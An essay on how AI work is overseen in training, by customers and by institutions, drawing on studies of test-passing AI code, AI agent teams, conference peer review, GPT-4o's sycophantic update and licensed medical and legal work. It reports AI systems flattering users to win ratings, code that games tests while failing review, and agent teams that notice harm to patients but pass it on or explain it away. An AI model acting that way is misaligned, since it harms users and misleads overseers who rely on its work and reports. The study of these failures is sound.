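Oversight of AI work happens at three levels. In training, a checker scores the model's attempts. Later, the customer reviews what the model produces. The third level consists of outside institutions. Courts and insurers usually deal with faulty work after it has done harm, but regulators and licensing bodies can act before then.

The incentives described so far support two opposite predictions. The optimistic one is that labs and customers both prefer work that is easy to check, so AI will reach well-overseen work first and badly overseen work late, when people may have better tools for checking it. The pessimistic one is that labs can train models without good oversight by using a proxy, a score that is easy to compute and roughly tracks quality. If the proxy covers only part of what makes the work good, models will improve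 at that part, customers will hand over more of the work, and faults in the rest will go unnoticed.

One way to compare the predictions is to have a careful expert judge AI work that has already passed the quick check. The optimists are right about that kind of work if the expert accepts nearly all of it. If the expert rejects a lot, it matters whether anyone reviews such work as carefully outside the experiment.

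### Code that passes its tests

Software should be the optimists' best case, because labs have tests and many projects have experienced reviewers. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares test results with reviewers' judgments. A PR (pull request) is a proposed change to a program, which the project's maintainers can accept ("merge") or refuse. Four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 changes by five AI models, 265 of which had passed the automatic tests, without knowing who had written them.

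METR also gave the maintainers 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so even good work often fails a second review. METR's figures imply that the maintainers accepted about 37% of the AI changes that had passed the tests. After adjusting for the maintainers' strictness, METR concludes that roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests weren't good enough to merge.

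Some of the rejected code was merely verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Other changes broke something elsewhere in the program or didn't fix the original fault. The tests rarely rejected a good repair. For 27 issues, maintainers reviewed changes that had failed the tests, and they found this mistake in only one. But tests can be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that programmers often write them to confirm one particular solution.

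The AI models had one attempt each, while human programmers usually get comments and try again. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now more than a year old. The evidence that the gap is growing is also weak. Maintainer acceptance rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, but that difference shrinks to 4 points, with a standard error of 12, when METR includes only models that were the best available at their release. (METR had made a smaller comparison in 2025, using 18 harder tasks, one model and its own staff as reviewers.)

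METR paid its maintainers by the hour, with a bonus for good reviews, so everyday reviewing may be less careful. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) covers changes by AI agents that were meant to reorganise code without altering what it does. Developers merged 73.5% of them. Many of the merged changes triggered new warnings from a standard code-quality program, often while removing old ones, and some triggered security warnings that nobody visibly discussed. A free program found these possible faults, so the cost of detecting them can't explain the lack of discussion.

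Failed tests also explain few of the refusals. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) classifies 600 rejected pull requests from agents, of which 99, or 17%, had failed builds or tests. Others duplicated existing work or added features that nobody wanted, and one maintainer complained that a change was "a LOT to review". Even working out why a project refused a change takes time. *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) reports that Alam, Mondal and Roy spent about 100 hours on 326 unmerged bug fixes, or 18 minutes each, and identified 12 reasons.

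Some maintainers save time by rejecting changes that appear to be AI-generated. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) includes cases where they closed a change because an AI had signed it, or gave no reason except that it looked AI-generated. This replaces one proxy with another. Maintainers will reject some good code this way, and contributors can get around the check by deleting the AI's signature.

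A company that pays its reviewers can also hold them accountable for errors found later, for example in audits, as *The Verification Shift* (Deloitte-HKU Lab for Organizational Transformation, 2026) recommends.

The pessimists are right that software tests miss a lot. But the maintainers in METR's study caught what the tests missed, and most projects can still reverse a bad change. The danger is greatest where AI produces more code than reviewers have time to read.

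### What happens when agents work in teams

A customer with too much code to read may ask other agents to check it. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether this works by giving the same job to a single Claude agent and to a team of nine agents (one project manager and eight programmers).

In one task, the agents built a program to decide which of 100 intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The instructions asked for a program that caught at least 95% of cases and kept the average cost per patient to $1,000. No program could meet both goals, so the agents had to choose which one to miss. The test included 28 sepsis patients, so catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 people, at an average cost of at least $1,445 per patient.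 A program that stayed within the budget could treat at most 14 people, so it would miss at least half of the cases.

Teams sacrificed more patients than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's program had a detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and at most about 5 points for the two weaker models. The next table shows the average effect across all five models of several changes to the team.

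| Arrangement | Share of sepsis cases caught, compared with the basic team |
|---|---|
| A single agent | +24 points |
| Team with a group chat | +13 points (not statistically significant) |
| Team with a written safety specification | +15 points |
| Team with one agent in charge of safety | +26 points |
| Team with both the specification and the safety lead | +32 points |

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data or notice the missed patients. Those that did notice were less likely to try to fix the problem, and sometimes passed it on or explained it away. Adjusting for these three behaviours reduced the single agent's advantage from 24 points to 4. This is only a correlation, and another Claude model labelled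 the behaviour. But the experiment with the safety lead, who could change any agent's files, supports the same explanation.

The researchers also tested review by dedicated reviewers, by fellow programmers and by the manager, each with and without instructions to focus on safety. None of these six setups reliably closed the gap. A customer who adds AI reviewers without making any of them responsible for the whole product may therefore get little extra oversight.

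A higher score isn't always better, because a program that treated everybody would catch every case. The researchers therefore used the single agent's choice as their standard, assuming it is roughly what a well-informed, responsible decision-maker would do. They tested only Claude models. On another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points, and diffusion of responsibility explained less of the difference. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave by testing one agent, or by testing a team on a different task.

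### Papers that are cheaper to write than to referee

In theoretical computer science, AI now helps people produce proofs faster than other experts can read them. STOC, a leading conference in the field, received about 800 submissions in each of 2025 and 2026, and its organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027. The public list for 2027 had 1,665 submissions, though the final number may be lower because authors who missed a later deadline for a compulsory video had to withdraw.

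The programme committee has 99 members, or about 17 papers for each before outside reviewers help. Other conferences have grown too. Submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, rose from 20,000 to 60,000 in a year. The AI conference AAAI received nearly 29,000 in 2026, about twice as many as the year before, and tripled its committee to 28,000 people, according to Verma (2026), in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*

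An increase in papers doesn't necessarily lower their quality. *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences*, by the computer scientist Uriel Feige (August 2026), reports that work done almost entirely by AI, and comparable in quality to papers at major conferences, was becoming more frequent. It proposes changing how conferences handle submissions in response. AI may not explain the whole increase in papers, since machine learning was growing quickly anyway. But reviewers have to read a paper before they know whether it is good, so even a large increase in good papers strains peer review.

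Besides errors, STOC's organisers worry that AI has made it easier for people to solve important problems without understanding the problem, the field or why anybody cares about it. Such authors can't act as a first check on their own work, and can't answer basic questions at a conference meant partly to help researchers learn from each other. Even when a program can check a formal proof, people still have to judge whether the result is interesting.

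The new rules try to make authors do more of the checking:

- Each author can appear on at most five submissions.
- Submissions are public and carry the authors' names.
- Authors must disclose substantial use of AI, and reviewers can also use it.
- An author must appear in a video explaining the paper.

The video must last 20 to 30 minutes, and authors can use AI to make the slides but must present the work themselves. STOC's instructions don't require reviewers to watch it, but allow them to reject a paper purely because the talk is poor. Watching all 1,665 videos would take about 700 hours, so the rule would add to the committee's work if reviewers watched them all. The rule works mainly by making submission take more effort. AI can write a paper in an afternoon, but an author still has to understand it to explain it convincingly.

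Disclosure alone is a weaker check. Kretschmer (2026) argues in *On AI Disclosures* that journals and conferences urgently need to require authors to detail how they used AI. This would help reviewers decide what to check, but authors who submit work they don't understand are probably the least likely to say so.

Some conferences are also automating the check. AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, gives every 2027 submission an AI review of its factual correctness, which human reviewers can use in their discussions. This division of work seems sensible if the reviewers still feel responsible for finding errors, but if they assume the AI has already found them, the conference will have the same problem as the agent teams.

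Research papers are a mixed case. AI has moved quickly into producing them, and experts can judge whether a paper is correct but can't keep up with the volume. The field's institutions noticed within about a year and changed their rules. STOC describes its new rules as experiments, and the first papers submitted under them won't receive decisions until February 2027.

### The flattering version of GPT-4o

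Consumer chat is clearer evidence for the pessimists than software or research. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then its main chatbot model, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI withdrew the update a few days later and published *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) to explain what had gone wrong.

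In reinforcement learning, OpenAI combines several signals into one reward, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery.

Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If ratings make up 20% of the reward, the honest answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6. At 40%, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.8. Training then makes flattery more likely, although nobody at the lab asked for it and both signals are individually reasonable. (A thumbs-down, as OpenAI notes, usually does mean that something went wrong.)

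The checks before launch had a similar weakness. The new model did well on OpenAI's automatic tests, but none of them tracked sycophancy, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the positive numbers than to these subjective doubts and launched the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

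Chatbot users judge the advice they get, but the model has learned to win their approval. A programmer can run a fix and see it fail, but someone who asks whether to leave a job or confront a relative may not find out for months whether the advice was good, and may never know what better advice would have been. User ratings are therefore a poor measure of advice in the conversations where bad advice would matter most. Chatbots also aren't bound by the licensing or professional duties that apply to counsellors.

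The shift towards agreeing with users was obvious enough for OpenAI to notice within two days. A smaller shift might have gone unnoticed for much longer, especially if it had raised users' ratings a little with every update.

OpenAI responded by returning users to an earlier version and adding tests for sycophancy to its launch process. It promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to stop a launch, even when it couldn't measure them precisely and user tests looked good. It also planned a testing phase for volunteers. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

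Long-term satisfaction is a better proxy than a thumbs-up, but it is still imperfect, since a person whose suspicions a chatbot confirms every day for a year might be very satisfied. OpenAI's promise to stop a launch because of testers' doubts would do more, if the company keeps it when a popular update is ready and a competitor has just released one. OpenAI would still be judging its own model, so outsiders would have difficulty telling whether it had kept the promise.

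### Work that needs a licence

Medicine and law have stronger outside oversight than software or chat, because a professional who signs bad work can lose the right to practise. That may be why Anthropic found no sign of people using Claude to authorise drug refills.

Utah has suspended some of the rules that kept doctors involved in renewing prescriptions. Its pilot programme, announced in January 2026, allows an AI agent from Doctronic to renew prescriptions for 192 drugs that treat chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. A doctor must have written the original prescription. Utah agreed not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company follows the safety and privacy terms of a contract, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026).

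In Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot in Utah, doctors review the AI's output for the first 250 patients, and the system automatically passes some cases to a doctor. Fortune (2026) reported that the system needed no doctor, which describes what is planned better than how the pilot began. The pilot was still in this review phase when Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* described the results of the first five months. The AI had recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It passed the other 28% of cases to a doctor, according to TechTarget.

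Out of 1,000 requests, that would mean 720 recommended renewals, and doctors would disagree with about 65 of them. Those 65 aren't necessarily mistakes, because doctors also disagree with each other, just as METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human code that their own projects had accepted. To interpret the 91% agreement rate, Utah would need to know how often two doctors agree about the same renewal. The sample was also small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, so the state has started an independent review.

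A trial of 250 patients would also probably miss a serious injury that happened once in 1,000 renewals. Better information might prevent some of these injuries. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) discusses whether the AI should have to check the patient's health records, and compares this with what doctors usually know when they renew a prescription. The comparison is fair because a busy doctor may approve a refill knowing little more than the patient's name and dose.

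The way Utah made the decision is more worrying than the early results. The clinicians in charge of the state's medical licensing say the pilot blindsided them, according to Medical Economics' *Can AI safely renew your patients' prescriptions?* (2026). A licensing system can't provide much oversight if another part of the government can exempt a company without consulting it. But Utah chose a narrow task, started with doctors checking every case and published the results, which is more than most companies do when they automate something.

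The courts have been the main influence on how lawyers use AI. In 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. The airline on the other side had looked for the cases and couldn't find them. Court filings get this kind of check because an opponent has a strong reason to look for mistakes. A will or a tenancy agreement may get no such check until there is a dispute. Lawyers remain responsible for both kinds of document, which gives them a reason to use AI for first drafts and read those drafts themselves, as one of the law firms in Anthropic's interviews did.

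Licensing doesn't fully explain why automation has been slow in law, because AI's legal work was also the weakest in Mertens and colleagues' study. Medicine is a better test of licensing's effect, since AI's written work scored higher there than in computing, yet AI tools still mostly assist doctors. Licensing and liability plausibly explain this, along with the need to do much medical work in person.

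These fields are the best support for the optimistic prediction. Strong oversight delayed full automation in them because the law required a person's approval, so the prediction depends on that requirement lasting. A state that wants cheaper healthcare has a reason to remove it, and doctors may be too scarce to keep reviewing every case.

### When a lab gives up capability

Labs don't always follow their incentives, although both predictions assume they do. In October 2026 the Chinese lab Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model that anybody can download and run on their own computers. Moonshot had removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training data and training environments, while keeping general programming.

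Hacking is close to an ideal subject for reinforcement learning because a program can immediately check whether an attack worked. Moonshot says it cut the hacking skills of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model. To measure the effect, it compared the model with a similar version trained without the cuts, testing how well each could find and exploit faults in real software. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) and Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) report the results.

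| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

Removing the most dangerous examples moved Moonshot's model from ahead of DeepSeek's to behind it, so the company did give something up. But the released model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor, which suggests that much of the ability comes with general programming skill.

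The sacrifice was probably also fairly small. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, less than a point behind Claude Opus 5.5, so most customers would hardly notice the change. Moonshot said it didn't want to release open weights that would extend the frontier of hacking ability. It may have had other reasons. A week earlier, China had proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware. Moonshot also couldn't recall the model if something went wrong, and it was less able to monitor use than a company with a closed model.

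OpenAI's withdrawal of the flattering version of GPT-4o is another case, since early users had liked it. In August 2026, OpenAI also restricted Astra to more secure research environments, which limited its own researchers' use of their best model. In all three cases, the lab acted on a harm that it could describe and, at least roughly, test for, so they are weaker evidence about how labs respond to slow or scattered harm, such as advice that is slightly too agreeable or code that gradually becomes harder to maintain.

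### Four fields, three levels of oversight

Overall, the optimistic prediction is better at explaining which professional work AI has reached first, and the pessimistic one is better at explaining what goes wrong after it arrives. Software came early and has good automatic tests, while full automation in medicine has been slow. Consumer chat is the main exception, because it reached an enormous audience early with little reliable oversight at any level. In software and research, oversight began fairly strong and is weakening because AI produces more work than people can review, which is close to the measurability gap that Catalini and colleagues predicted. (The comparison leaves out AI research inside labs, where there is no outside customer to review the work.)

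| Field | Checker in training | Customer's review | Outside institutions | Which prediction fits better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Good at finding code that doesn't work, poor at judging maintainability | Often good, but short of time | Few, and programmers need no licence | Optimistic about where AI started, pessimistic about quality |
| Research papers | Very good for formal proofs, poor for importance | Weak if authors don't understand their own papers | Expert reviewers, now overloaded; STOC is testing new rules | Mixed |
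| Consumer chat | Weak where it relies on user ratings | Weak, because users may prefer flattery and can't easily judge advice | Little that works like a professional licence | Pessimistic |
| Medicine and law | Harder to build, because outcomes can take years | Good where a professional reads the work before signing | Strong, though Utah has exempted one company from some rules | Optimistic so far |
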